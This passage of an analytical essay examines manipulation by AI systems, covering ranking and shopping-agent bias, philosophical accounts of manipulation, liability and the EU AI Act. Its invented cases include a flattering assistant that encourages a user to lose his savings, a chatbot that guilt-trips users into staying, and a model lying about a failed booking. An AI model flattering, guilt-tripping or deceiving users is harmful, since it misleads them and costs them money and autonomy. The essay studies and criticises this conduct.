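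In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured the power of search engines without needing their cooperation. They wrote a browser extension that hid each page of search results for about 40 milliseconds while it rearranged the page at random. In some cases it swapped the first result with the second or third, and in others it hid ads and shopping boxes. For five months it recorded which results 85 people clicked on during their ordinary searches, nearly all on Google.

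People clicked on Google's top result in 43% of searches when it kept its place and in 24% when the extension moved it down one place. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. Among searches that produced a shopping box, moving the top result down and showing ads and boxes above it reduced its clicks by 66%. Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average, but Google's own choice got more clicks in first place than other results did there, so people weren't following position alone.

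The researchers modelled the rearrangements on a real case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison services while displaying its own in prominent boxes, and the European Union's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Google made those changes deliberately, but the extension moved clicks just as effectively with no commercial purpose. An engineer who reordered the results by mistake would do the same, and the company's market position determines how many people such a mistake affects.

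The researchers contacted the participants personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. A click is also a minor outcome to measure. A search engine that always put the best answer first would have a lot of performative power too, and its users would welcome that.

### When software does the shopping

The shared default was a hypothetical case, but tests of shopping agents, which compare and choose products for a user, have found something very similar. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) summarises two of these tests. In the ACES benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 picked products from the top half of a list 77% of the time. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved similarly, and the bias persisted when the agents received the list as plain text. In the Magentic Marketplace study, agents favoured the first offer they received so strongly that answering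 quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage that quality did.

Newer models have replaced the ones in the ACES tests and may behave differently. No developer has an obvious reason to want its agent to prefer the top of a list, so this tendency is probably a by-product of training. The search experiment showed that people have it too. But people differ in how strongly they respond to position, while millions of copies of one model respond in much the same way. Affonso argues that this makes agents easier to exploit, because a trick that works once will keep working.

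He tested the idea in a simulated market with six sellers, a platform and a buying agent. The agent scores each product $i$ as

$$U_i = \alpha q_i - \beta p_i + B_i$$

where $q_i$ is quality, $p_i$ is price and $B_i$ adds up the agent's biases, such as a bonus for appearing near the top. Products with higher scores are more likely to sell. The platform decides how much its ranking depends on quality and how much on what sellers pay, and sellers decide how heavily to pack their descriptions with persuasive wording. Both learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, and neither communicates with the other.

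| Who learns | Buyer's gain (quality minus price) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When both sides learn, buyers lose more than twice the 17.4% they would lose if the two effects simply added up. The platform learns that selling the top places is profitable, which lets poor products reach the positions the agent favours, and the sellers' wording then makes those positions more valuable. Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion. "Collusion" is a strong word, since nobody makes or needs an agreement, but the lack of an agreement is also why he thinks it would be hard to address under competition law.

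Buyers do better when only the sellers learn. In this market the best products have the highest profit margins, so their makers can afford the most persuasive descriptions, and an honest ranking keeps those products at the top. In a further test, Affonso fixed the weight of payments in the ranking and let only the sellers learn. The sellers' efforts harmed buyers when the ranking ignored quality completely, but not when payments counted for two thirds of the ranking.

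The simulation shows that such harm can arise from ordinary profit-seeking, but not how large it would be in a real shop. Affonso built the biases into the agent, and the agent never learns. Its developer can't correct it, and buyers can't switch to another agent or platform. When he removed the bias towards position but kept the sellers' persuasive wording, buyers were better off, so the harm depends on a flaw that a real developer might fix.

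Real sellers are already adapting, without OpenAI or the other developers having to ask them to rewrite product descriptions. AdExchanger describes "massive demand" for services that help brands appear in AI answers, and Amazon now sells a product that lets brands pay to influence what its AI search shows.

Agents that complete purchases themselves are newer. In December 2026 OpenAI made its personal agents, Dots, available to everyone who pays for ChatGPT Plus, according to Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant*. In the United States they can also buy things. A Dot may suggest something before its user thinks to look for it, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much price, reviews or other factors affect those suggestions.

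OpenAI told Digiday that it doesn't use what a Dot learns to target ads. It is concentrating on the product before considering how advertising might fit in, so ads remain possible. Even without ads, a slight preference for the first item on a list would matter more in such an agent than in a search engine, because a person who searches sees the other results.

### Competition, labels and leaving

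Users can go elsewhere, which gives companies a good reason not to push any of this too far. In the model that Hardt and colleagues analyse, having just two firms with perfectly interchangeable services can reduce performative power to zero, because people leave a firm that makes demands on them. Wu and colleagues also accept that a platform's survival often depends on whether people find it helpful, so a chatbot that kept recommending overpriced flights might lose its owner more money than it earned in commissions.

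Users do have alternatives to ChatGPT. Gemini reached a billion monthly users in August 2026 (Southern, *Google Gemini Passes 1B Monthly Users, 63% Now Use Voice*, 2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) cites research in which 80% of people who use AI tools had tried ChatGPT and 48% had tried Gemini, so at least 28% must have tried both. People who dislike ads can use Claude or pay for one of ChatGPT's more expensive plans. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) predicts that users will prefer assistants without ads. It adds that the companies running assistants have little incentive to pass on ads from other people's web pages, so someone who lets an assistant read the web for them may see less advertising than before.

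Users can also resist this influence without leaving the product. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated part of the flight experiment with ten open-source models and two OpenAI models, and tested prompts an ordinary customer might type. The most effective, a single sentence of about thirty tokens (roughly, word fragments), cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in the open-source models and eliminated them in OpenAI's. This suggests that the models could already compare the flights fairly. But customers would think to type such a prompt only if they already suspected the recommendations were biased.

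Competition has the same weakness. Customers can only leave a company over what they notice, and Tang's participants preferred a chatbot whose ads they couldn't see. Competition hasn't kept advertising out either, since the companies behind three of the most popular assistants now sell ads in their AI products. Some users also can't pay to avoid ads. Advertising helps fund free access for people who can't afford a subscription, and they can least easily leave.

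Google marks the ads in AI Mode as "Sponsored". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* quotes Google as saying that people click on sponsored products there about as often as on others. The click rate can't show whether the ads are as useful as the ordinary results or the label makes little difference. Ryan Liu, a co-author of the flight study, told Yashee of the *Indian Express* that people can recognise an ad on Instagram by the borders of the post, whereas an ad in a chatbot's reply can begin in the middle of a sentence. The models in that study usually failed to mention sponsorship, so a company that wants reliable labels should have its interface add them instead of relying on the model.

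Labels wouldn't reveal a shopping agent's bias, because there is no sponsor to name. Switching agents wouldn't help much either if the rivals share the bias, as the three models in the ACES test did. Developers could shuffle each list before the agent reads it, but that would discard any information about quality in an honest ranking. Competition would push developers to do this only if buyers could tell that one agent chose better than another, which is hard for someone who never sees the rest of the list.

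## Where the accounts of manipulation fail to sort cases

A shopping agent that favours items at the top of a list can cost its users money, but hardly any definition of manipulation covers this behaviour, perhaps rightly. Other cases are harder because the definitions contradict each other and each has at least one implication that is hard to accept.

### Two more cases

The five test cases leave several of the accounts looking alike. Two further cases, both invented, pull them apart.

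6. The accurate warning. A health service uses software to remind people to take their blood pressure pills. The software tries out many messages without checking whether they are true, and keeps whichever one gets the most people to take the pills. The winner tells them that stopping would raise their risk of a stroke. This is true, and for most of them it is the best reason to take the pills.
7. The copied guilt trip. A chatbot runs on a model that has learned only to predict human text. When a user says he is going to bed, it writes, "After everything I've done for you, you're leaving?" He feels guilty and stays. Nothing in the model's training depended on how anyone reacted to this phrase.

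### The verdicts

In the table, "yes" means the influence is manipulation under that account for at least some of the people it affects. "Unclear" means the account doesn't determine an answer, either because the answer depends on a detail the case leaves open or because the account is vague on that point. The answers assume the software has no intentions of its own.

| Account | Video feed | Flattering assistant | Sponsored answer | Shared default | Indispensable supplier | Accurate warning | Copied guilt trip |
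|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to lead someone astray (early Noggle, Renzo) | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Aim plus recklessness (Baron) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | No | No | No |
| Effect on the person (Barnhill, later Noggle) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
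| Bypasses judgement, and exists because it does (Pepp and co-authors) | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Behaviour that an injustice explains (Klenk) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear |

In the hidden influence row, "exploiting" a weakness doesn't require an aim. The last row is mostly unclear because it depends on what people are entitled to, such as whether shoppers have a right to an impartial comparison. The table omits the incentive approach because it doesn't define manipulation. That approach would flag both the accurate warning and the video feed, since in each case the software gains by changing what people do.

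The strict intention accounts count none of the seven cases as manipulation, so they treat an infuriating feed the same as a true medical reminder. Their defenders can fairly reply that the feed's developer was careless, which is a different complaint. But this means the accounts can only distinguish the seven cases from what Iago did, not from one another.

Baron's version depends on what the company knew and how much care it took, which someone with access to its records could often find out. But a health service that never considered what its software might send would be as reckless as the developer of the video feed, even though its patients received good advice.

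Accounts based only on the effect give perhaps the most natural set of answers in the table, but they also count accidents as manipulation, such as the stranger who reminded Daniel of his drinking days. Suppose a feed picks videos at random and one evening shows a man ten infuriating ones in a row. He gets as angry as the users of the trained feed and watches for as long, so on these accounts the random feed has manipulated him too. But the next evening it will probably show him something else, while the trained feed will go on infuriating people for as long as that keeps them watching. The explanatory condition captures this difference.

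On the indifference view, the accurate warning is manipulative because the software would have sent a false rumour if the rumour had worked better. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk says that a marketer who puts up a poster about the real benefits of a new medicine needn't care about the ends of everyone who passes by. The software is still manipulative on this view, because it is indifferent to whether its messages inform people, which is different from being indifferent to their ends.

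Klenk can accept that the warning is manipulative but harmless, as he does with songs that get small children into their coats. His reply makes some sense, because the software may pick a frightening falsehood next month, but that is a reason to worry about the software. A patient who takes the pill for the reason given in the warning has lost nothing, and it would be strange to tell her that the warning manipulated her.

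### The model, the company and the market

In their post for Cardiff University, Pepp and her co-authors ask why a behaviour is present, and the copied guilt trip has several explanations. The model writes the phrase because it resembles the text the model learned to predict. The phrase did not become more probable in training by making anyone feel guilty. But people write and say such things partly because they work. For generations, parents and lovers have used them to make someone stay, and their listeners have learned to use them too. So the phrase's power to get round people's judgement is part of the explanation, although it worked for other speakers on other people.

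A chatbot may say "don't leave me" because it learned the phrase from text by people who used it to make others stay. If an account of manipulation counts that history, it implies that a parrot that picked up the phrase from its owner manipulates every visitor who hears it. If the account counts only the model's own training, the chatbot doesn't manipulate the user, even though the user feels as guilty as he would if the model had learned the phrase from rewards.

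The narrower reading seems better. The parrot will repeat itself whether or not anyone stays, and so will the chatbot. But what happened in training has to count, not whether the tactic has worked on real people before. If one of the models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users later lied to real people about a failed booking, it would be using a tactic it had learned because the tactic worked in training, even though it had never worked on a real person.

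A company can change whether the chatbot counts as manipulative without changing the model. Suppose a developer offers two versions of the chatbot and keeps the one whose users stay longer, which they do because of the guilt trips. The phrase now persists because of its effect on the company's own users. Competition between companies can have the same result, as it could for flattery, even if no company compares two versions. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), describe a related proposal by Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt, who treat manipulation by systems that maximise engagement as an emergent phenomenon, closer to collective action than to anything a single agent intends.

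Whether the accurate warning counts as manipulative also depends on whether we assess the software or the health service. Suppose a doctor at the service deletes every false or misleading message before the software starts its tests. The software still selects messages without regard to whether they give patients good reasons, but the service does take this into account, because the doctor would have deleted the winning message if it had given patients no good reason. On Klenk's test, the software's choice is still manipulative, but the service's is not.

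These answers are consistent as long as it is clear what each is about. An engineer who wants to know whether retraining would remove the guilt trip needs an explanation of how training produced it. But retraining alone won't help if the company's product tests keep bringing the guilt trip back. So anyone using an account that relies on explanation should specify whether they are judging the model, the company's choice of model, or the market, because "the chatbot is manipulative" could refer to any of the three.

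### Whose reasons count

Nearly all the accounts involve comparing people's thinking with some standard of good thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions objective, subjective, moral and prudential reasons among the possible standards, and says that an account of manipulation as interference with reasons is hard to evaluate until its proponents specify which kind of reasons they mean.

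Klenk gives an example in which the choice matters. Suppose there is plenty of evidence in favour of voting for Joe Biden, and Kelly wants Bart to do so. Bart trusts only sources that support Donald Trump, so Kelly appeals instead to his love of donkeys, the symbol of Biden's party, and to his firm belief that anyone associated with donkeys deserves office. Bart reaches a conclusion that the evidence supports, but for a reason that anyone else would find ridiculous. Klenk isn't sure whether Kelly has manipulated him.

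The same doubt can arise about the accurate warning. An 88-year-old patient may care more about the dizziness her pills cause than about a stroke she might have in ten years. The message gives her a good reason to take the pills by her doctor's standard, but a weak one by her own. If she obeys because the word "stroke" frightens her, the message may well have led her astray by her own standard. The software would send her the same message whichever standard applies.

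A true and relevant message can also be one-sided. Barnhill, in *How philosophy might contribute to the practical ethics of online manipulation*, discusses Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, which built a database of voters it might win over and the issues they cared about most. It then sent them information about his positions on those issues. Barnhill supposes for the sake of argument that every message was true and left voters with correct beliefs. The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp would not call this psychological manipulation, because it works by improving people's understanding. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's test is whether an influence sufficiently engages people's capacity to reflect and deliberate, so whether the campaign manipulated voters depends on whether they should have reflected on more of Obama's positions. On Noggle's early account, the answer depends on how well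 informed the campaign thought a voter ought to be.

No definition of manipulation includes a theory of how much a voter should know. People applying a definition have to supply that theory themselves, and those who supply different theories will disagree about the case even when they use the same definition. Engineers face a similar problem when they choose a baseline for measuring a recommender's effect on people.

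*Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (Cohen, 2025) argues that rational persuasion and other kinds of influence are too entangled for the contrast between them to identify manipulation. The accurate warning is an example, because the word "stroke" informs patients and frightens them at the same time, and some fear is appropriate. The software's records show that more people took their pills, but they don't show whether the information or the fear led them to do so.

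### Minds and options

The psychological accounts do not count the shared default or the indispensable supplier as manipulation, because nobody in those cases has to reason badly. A shopper who lets an assistant choose her kettle to save an hour is being sensible even if she pays slightly too much, and so are the schools that adapt to their supplier's new terms.

A broader definition could include them, but it would also cover ordinary conduct. Faden and Beauchamp, as Barnhill summarises their view, recognise manipulation of options, which covers adding or removing options, offering rewards and threatening punishments. A supplier that withdraws a feature removes an option, but so does a bakery that stops making rye bread. Barnhill notes that someone who pays a babysitter a fair wage hasn't normally manipulated her, although he has offered her a reward.

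Claudia Mills reserves the word "manipulation" for attempts to alter the internal side of a choice, such as the chooser's beliefs, and so would leave out the supplier. Her criterion also has trouble sorting cases. When Irving threatens to end his friendship with Tonya unless she does what he wants, he changes her options, because she can no longer have both her plan and his friendship. When Iago leaves Desdemona's handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious, he changes Othello's beliefs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Mills's criterion counts only Iago's tactic as manipulation, though Irving's threat tampers with Tonya's feelings at least as directly as the handkerchief tampers with Othello's. A chatbot could make a threat like Irving's by telling a user it will never speak to them again unless they do what it wants.

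People also talk about manipulating things that have no mind, such as currencies and elections. Barnhill thinks such charges may express several concerns about a process: that someone who should have stayed out influenced it, that the influence disrupted the way it regulates itself, that it distorted the outcome, or that it was covert. Some of these concerns fit the shared default well. Sales depend on the order of a list when they should depend on price and quality, and the market can't easily correct the error because shoppers don't see it.

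That is a real complaint, but it is about the market. If a newspaper reported that the assistant "manipulates shoppers", readers would probably think that it had deceived the shoppers or played on their feelings, and they would look for the wrong remedy. Warning shoppers about psychological tricks would not stop the assistant from picking the first kettle. It seems better to keep "manipulation" for influence on people's thinking and to use other words for effects on their options.

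### Views that expect no sharp line

Some philosophers think the search for a definition was a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that "manipulation" shows "combinatorial vagueness". The word is connected with features such as deception, pressure, shrewdness, playing on non-rational impulses, inhibiting deliberation and being unethical, but none of these is necessary or sufficient by itself.

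Her view predicts the disagreement in the table. The copied guilt trip applies pressure and plays on an impulse but involves no shrewdness. The video feed plays on impulses without deceiving anyone about what is in the videos. Some would say that the indispensable supplier applies pressure and acts unethically, which makes it less obvious that "manipulation" is the wrong word. But Ackerman's list won't settle any of these disputes. Using the list to decide whether an influence is wrong would also be circular, since being unethical is one of the features on it.

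Cohen's account is more detailed. The next chapter of his book, *Manipulation: The Anatomy*, treats manipulation as a cluster concept: an influence is closer to a typical case of manipulation the more of ten criteria it meets. Two of these concern the kind and intensity of the influencer's intention. The others are

- getting into the target's head,
- exploiting psychological vulnerability,
- bypassing or subverting rational control,
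- lack of transparency,
- the effect on the target,
- acting for the influencer's own sake,
- making the target a pawn in a grand plan, and
- influencing someone in a situation where people don't expect it.

Iago meets almost all ten. On a rough count, the video feed meets five or six, since it exploits a vulnerability, weakens viewers' control, works in ways they can't see, has an effect they wouldn't want and benefits the company. The copied guilt trip meets four or five. It isn't meant to benefit anyone, but few people expect software to make them feel guilty. The supplier and the shared default each meet one or two, and the accurate warning meets perhaps one, because patients don't know how the software chose it.

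This order is plausible, and it avoids calling the feed either exactly as manipulative as Iago or not manipulative at all. But the criteria surely don't all matter equally, and Cohen relies on perception to determine which combinations qualify as manipulation. People who perceive the guilt trip differently therefore can't resolve their disagreement by counting the criteria it meets.

The accurate warning also poses a difficulty for Cohen's cluster account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen holds that seeing an influence as manipulation involves seeing it through the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism. The metaphor fits the health service's software, which tries one message after another and keeps the one that produces the behaviour. Yet the message meets almost none of the account's criteria. Cohen could answer that the metaphor fits how the software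 searches, not what the message does to the patient. In that case, the cluster account also needs to specify whether it applies to the search or to the message's effect on the patient.

### Asking about something else

Barnhill advises against spending time on defining manipulation when the aim is to deal with online influence, though she doesn't claim that a definition is impossible. Her reasons are that philosophers are unlikely to agree on one and that a neat definition may leave out harmful influence. If the best account required covertness, for example, an openly racist advertisement might drop out of the discussion because critics had mistakenly called it manipulative. When people call an influence manipulative, she would instead ask which feature bothers them and whether that feature is a problem.

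This approach works well for most of the cases. The trouble with the flattering assistant is false confidence, and with the sponsored answer it may be undisclosed payment. The copied guilt trip makes someone feel guilty about going to bed. The only trouble with the accurate warning is that nobody checked it. Barnhill also recommends looking at effects on whole systems, so she can discuss the shared default and the supplier without having to claim that anyone interfered with a person's thinking.

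Her advice still requires standards. She would ask whether an emotional reaction is appropriate, by whose standard, and whether the situation calls for deliberation. A viewer may insist that the videos made him as angry as he should be. But it is easier to argue about whether his anger is appropriate when the meaning of "manipulation" isn't also in dispute.

Sophie Gibert holds that manipulation is wrong if, only if and because it influences someone's practical reasoning, other than by giving additional reasons, in a way that infringes one of their other rights against interference. Parmer (2024) quotes and criticises this view in *Manipulation in Work and Play*. Gibert's examples include a saleswoman who shows a customer the expensive suits first so that he will pay more for a tie, and a basketball player whose taunts lead an opponent to take foolish risks. Both tactics make someone reason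 worse, but Gibert thinks that neither is wrong for that reason. Parmer replies that the ethics of such tactics is controversial.

On Gibert's view, the accurate warning is acceptable because it infringes no right. If people have a right not to be misled, it would cover a sponsored answer that hides the payment, and perhaps the flattering assistant. The video feed is harder to condemn because people have no obvious right not to see infuriating videos on a service they chose to open, so a critic would have to find a right that the feed infringes. The supplier may infringe a right against arbitrary power, but not by influencing anyone's reasoning in the way Gibert has in mind.

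Parmer objects that Gibert posits rights too readily. In one example, Molly wants to date Tom, who isn't tall. She tells him, truthfully, that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert says this is wrong because Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer says that appealing to this right is ad hoc without a general theory of which rights people have. He adds that arguments about rights may be no easier to settle than arguments about definitions, particularly as one of the rights could be a right against manipulation.

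Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, agrees with Gibert that manipulation isn't wrong as such, and argues that no feature that makes acts wrong, such as deception or exploitation, is present in every case. He also thinks human relations depend on manipulation as a "social lubricant". A guest who praises a nervous host's dull dinner is being kind. The flattering assistant is like this guest when it praises a birthday poem, but not when it praises a plan to spend someone's savings on a café. If Cohen is right, a "yes" in the table wouldn't show that anyone has grounds for complaint.

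### The case for keeping a definition

In Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), Klenk objects to accounts that only list features of manipulation. Designers who follow a list may find that its items conflict, for instance if making a system more transparent makes it harder to prevent harm. A list also doesn't explain why its items belong together or deserve the same moral response. This becomes a legal problem when a government bans and punishes manipulation. Barnhill could answer that governments should ban the troubling features by name. Sunstein doubts that any precise definition captures the ordinary concept, but thinks an approximate one is good enough for a legal right against some kinds of manipulation.

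*On the concept of political manipulation* defends a single concept of manipulation by comparing it with coercion. People disagree about when a state may coerce its citizens, but the examples they argue about share a feature that makes them coercion. Similarly, a dispute about whether a campaign's targeted messages were legitimate isn't evidence that "manipulation" has no definition.

Defenders can also point out that many of the "unclear" entries in the table reflect missing facts. A doctor can define a heart attack precisely and still need a blood test to know whether a patient has had one. Pepp and her co-authors' account makes the case of the flattering assistant depend on whether agreement earned approval by bypassing people's judgement. An experiment could help to answer that, but nobody would know to run it without the definition. A definition of manipulation can also exclude the supplier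 without being faulty, just as a definition of theft can exclude fraud.

A defender could deal with the two remaining cases, the accurate warning and the copied guilt trip, by combining parts of the existing accounts. On the combined definition, an influence is manipulative if it leads people to think or act on grounds they would reject on reflection, and if a person, a training process or a company's tests selected it at least partly because it does so. The video feed then manipulates those viewers who would reject their reasons for staying. The accurate warning doesn't manipulate patients who would accept the reason it gives them, and the stranger at Daniel's dinner still isn't manipulative. The guilt trip isn't manipulative while it is only a copy, but it becomes manipulative if a company keeps the chatbot because users who feel guilty stay longer.

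This definition has drawbacks. It implies that Klenk's politician, who wins votes with good arguments she doesn't believe in, isn't manipulating voters, and applying it requires a view about what people would reject on reflection. "At least partly" is also a matter of degree. Viewers' anger might explain almost all of one feed's choices and 2% of another's, and Ackerman and Cohen are right that no definition will show exactly where between them manipulation begins.

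## Who is responsible for influence that nobody intended

Suppose the man with the café takes the flattering assistant's encouragement seriously, opens for business and loses his savings. He may not care whether the assistant manipulated him, but he wants to know whether anyone owes him anything. The developer might, even if nobody there wanted him to believe the café would succeed. Intention matters less for responsibility than for the definition of manipulation, but it still matters somewhat because some senses of "responsible" require it.

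### Blame, fault, liability and shared duties

Blame for what someone aimed to do is the hardest kind of responsibility to establish. It fits Renzo's account and Noggle's early account, on which a manipulator aims to make someone reason badly. On those accounts, nobody in the five test cases deserves this kind of blame.

Fault for carelessness requires only that someone took less care than a reasonable person would have. The American judge Learned Hand put the idea as a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

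$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $L$ is the loss it would prevent and $P$ is the probability of that loss without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reliable test for flattery costs $200,000, and that a developer that skips it has a 10% chance of releasing a model that costs its users $5 million. The expected loss is $500,000, so skipping the test is negligent. If the test cost $1 million, skipping it would not be, and the users would bear their own losses. This kind of responsibility suits Klenk's indifference view, and also Pepp and her co-authors, who want investigators to ask what precautions a company took. Baron's reckless manipulator is a worse case, since he knows of the risk and runs it anyway.

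Under liability without fault, the developer pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. In the example, it would owe the $5 million even if the test had been too expensive to be worth running, so it has a reason to look for a cheaper test that no court would have thought to require. Accounts that define manipulation by its effect fit this rule best, because they also disregard the influencer's intentions. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a revised directive that extends this kind of liability to defective software. It covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not purely financial loss, so it would not help the man with the café.

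Iris Marion Young, who described Sandy's search for a flat, thought that looking for a culprit was the wrong response to such cases. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she argued that everyone whose ordinary actions help sustain an unjust structure shares a duty to work with others to change it, and that those with more power or more to gain from the way things are must do more. She accepted that victims may share this duty. In the case of the indispensable supplier, it would fall on the developer, the education ministry and the schools. The idea has a practical weakness, because a duty that everyone shares is easy to neglect and no school can sue for breach of it.

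None of these options holds the software itself responsible. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that the law will eventually have to do so, because AI agents make decisions that no human reviews. They propose a new kind of company, owned by people but run by AIs, that could own property and lose it in court. Their argument doesn't require AIs to be conscious, but it assumes that they pursue goals and would change their behaviour to protect their resources. The risk of losing money would not make an assistant flatter less if it had only learned a habit of agreeing. Its owner might retrain it, which is a reason to penalise the owner.

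These views and responsibilities are only loosely paired, since someone who agrees with Renzo can still hold a developer liable for carelessness. The definition of manipulation matters again when a legal rule contains the word.

### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited companies from selling or using an AI system if all of the following are true:

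- it deploys a technique that is subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive;
- the technique has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group;
- it does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have; and
- this causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

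The AI Act's word "purposefully" seems to require intention, while its phrase "or the effect" seems to reject that requirement. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* reject it too. In the Commission's view, a technique is purposefully manipulative if someone designed it to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, or if it "objectively" aims to do so, even if no human intended it. The guidelines give two examples of how a system might learn such techniques without being asked to. Its training data may contain many of them, or using them may earn approval from the people who rate its answers.

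Manipulative behaviour is excepted if it is "merely incidental" and the developer has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. The guidelines don't define "incidental". On the obvious reading, which Pepp and her co-authors would give, a technique is incidental if its effect on people doesn't explain why it is there. That would make the copied guilt trip incidental, but the Commission's own example about training data suggests the opposite. The condition about precautions also combines two separate questions, why a behaviour exists and how careful the developer was. Failing to test for a guilt trip doesn't give it a purpose. The condition makes more sense as policy, since it stops a developer that never checked from claiming that the behaviour was an accident.

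Courts may read the word more strictly. The guidelines are not binding, as Justine Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory points out. The Commission also says that judges should interpret Article 5 narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The Commission says the distortion must be substantial, but a regulator can act before it happens if the system is capable of causing it. Regulators usually consider the effect on an average member of the group concerned, but may consider a particular individual when the influence is personalised. The final text refers only to behaviour, although Franklin and colleagues had wanted it to cover preferences too. However, the Commission counts interference with how people form opinions and beliefs as part of the impairment. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial,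 and its seriousness depends partly on how long it lasts and how vulnerable the victims are.

Carelessness matters at this last stage, in judging whether harm was reasonably likely. The Commission considers it particularly relevant whether the developer could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. For example, a developer might build a well-being chatbot to make users healthier, but the chatbot encourages some of them to exercise without rest or water until one has a heart attack. The developer breaks the law if it took no appropriate measures to prevent this.

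Two of the test cases come out as follows.

| Condition | Flattering assistant | Shared default |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Probably met, since approval ratings rewarded the flattery | Probably not met, since picking the first product isn't a way of working on the shopper's mind |
| Distorted behaviour | Met if the user would otherwise have kept his savings | Doubtful, although she ends up with a different kettle |
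| Impaired decision | Probably met, since he misjudges the risk | Doubtful, since she sensibly delegated the choice |
| Significant harm | Met by the loss of his savings, but not by praise for a bad poem | Not met, since each shopper loses very little |

Both cases face bigger obstacles than the lack of intention. With the flattering assistant, it would be hard to prove that the praise caused the investment, and the developer's best defence would be a record of testing for flattery. The shared default falls outside the ban mostly because its harm is spread so thinly. The Commission considers the number of people affected when judging how serious a harm is, but it also requires the effects on individuals to be "material and significant in each case". A tendency that costs ten million shoppers £2 each is therefore not banned, although they lose £20 million in total. Structural critics would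 say that this kind of harm most needs a rule.

The guidelines also don't ban a companion app merely for holding people's attention by seeming human, as long as it isn't likely to cause them serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that the Act is unlikely to prevent damage that builds up over months of seemingly insignificant conversations. He also doubts that telling users they are talking to a machine will help, since some evidence suggests that such labels make people trust it more. The Commission accepts that psychological harm can accumulate, so the gap Krook describes comes more from the difficulty of proof than from the wording of the rules.

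Amendments that took effect in July 2026 rolled back nothing already in force and added two prohibitions to Article 5, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These have applied since 2 December. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a developer breaks the new rules if it intends its system to produce such images, or if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and its safeguards are inadequate. According to the text published by the Council of the EU, users are covered only if they act for the purpose of making the material, not if they produce it by accident. These separate tests for developers and users are clearer than the phrase "purposefully manipulative" in Article 5(1)(a) and would be a good model for revising it, although a forbidden image is easier to recognise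 than an impaired decision.

No regulator appears to have announced a case under Article 5(1)(a) by early December 2026. The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. But the Office's first formal requests for information, described in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, were about model safety, monitoring and copyright. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the law's first enforcement test concerns AI agents that hacked outside organisations.

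### Harmful design in court

American courts have gone further without having to call the conduct "manipulation". On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said their platforms had harmed her. The day before, a New Mexico jury had ruled against Meta in a case over harms to children, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports. Penalties in that case came to $942 million. In June, a judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). In July, Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported that Meta had appealed.

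A plaintiff can prove negligence without proving that anyone wanted to hurt them. But the verdict was not a ruling on influence that nobody intended. The thousands of similar lawsuits allege that the companies knowingly tried to addict children, which the companies deny. The lawsuits also object to features that engineers chose, such as autoplay and infinite scroll. A developer would have only a weak argument for treating a feed differently if it learned by itself to show infuriating videos, because the developer also chose to train the feed on watch time and could have checked what it had learned.

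Most of the other cases have ended in settlements, which don't decide points of law. In August, Meta settled with nearly every US state and territory. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) puts the amount at $17.1 billion, while other reports put it at around $18 billion. Meta also settled with two teenagers in October, leaving Snap as the only defendant expected to stand trial in their case (*Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, The Korea Times, 2026).

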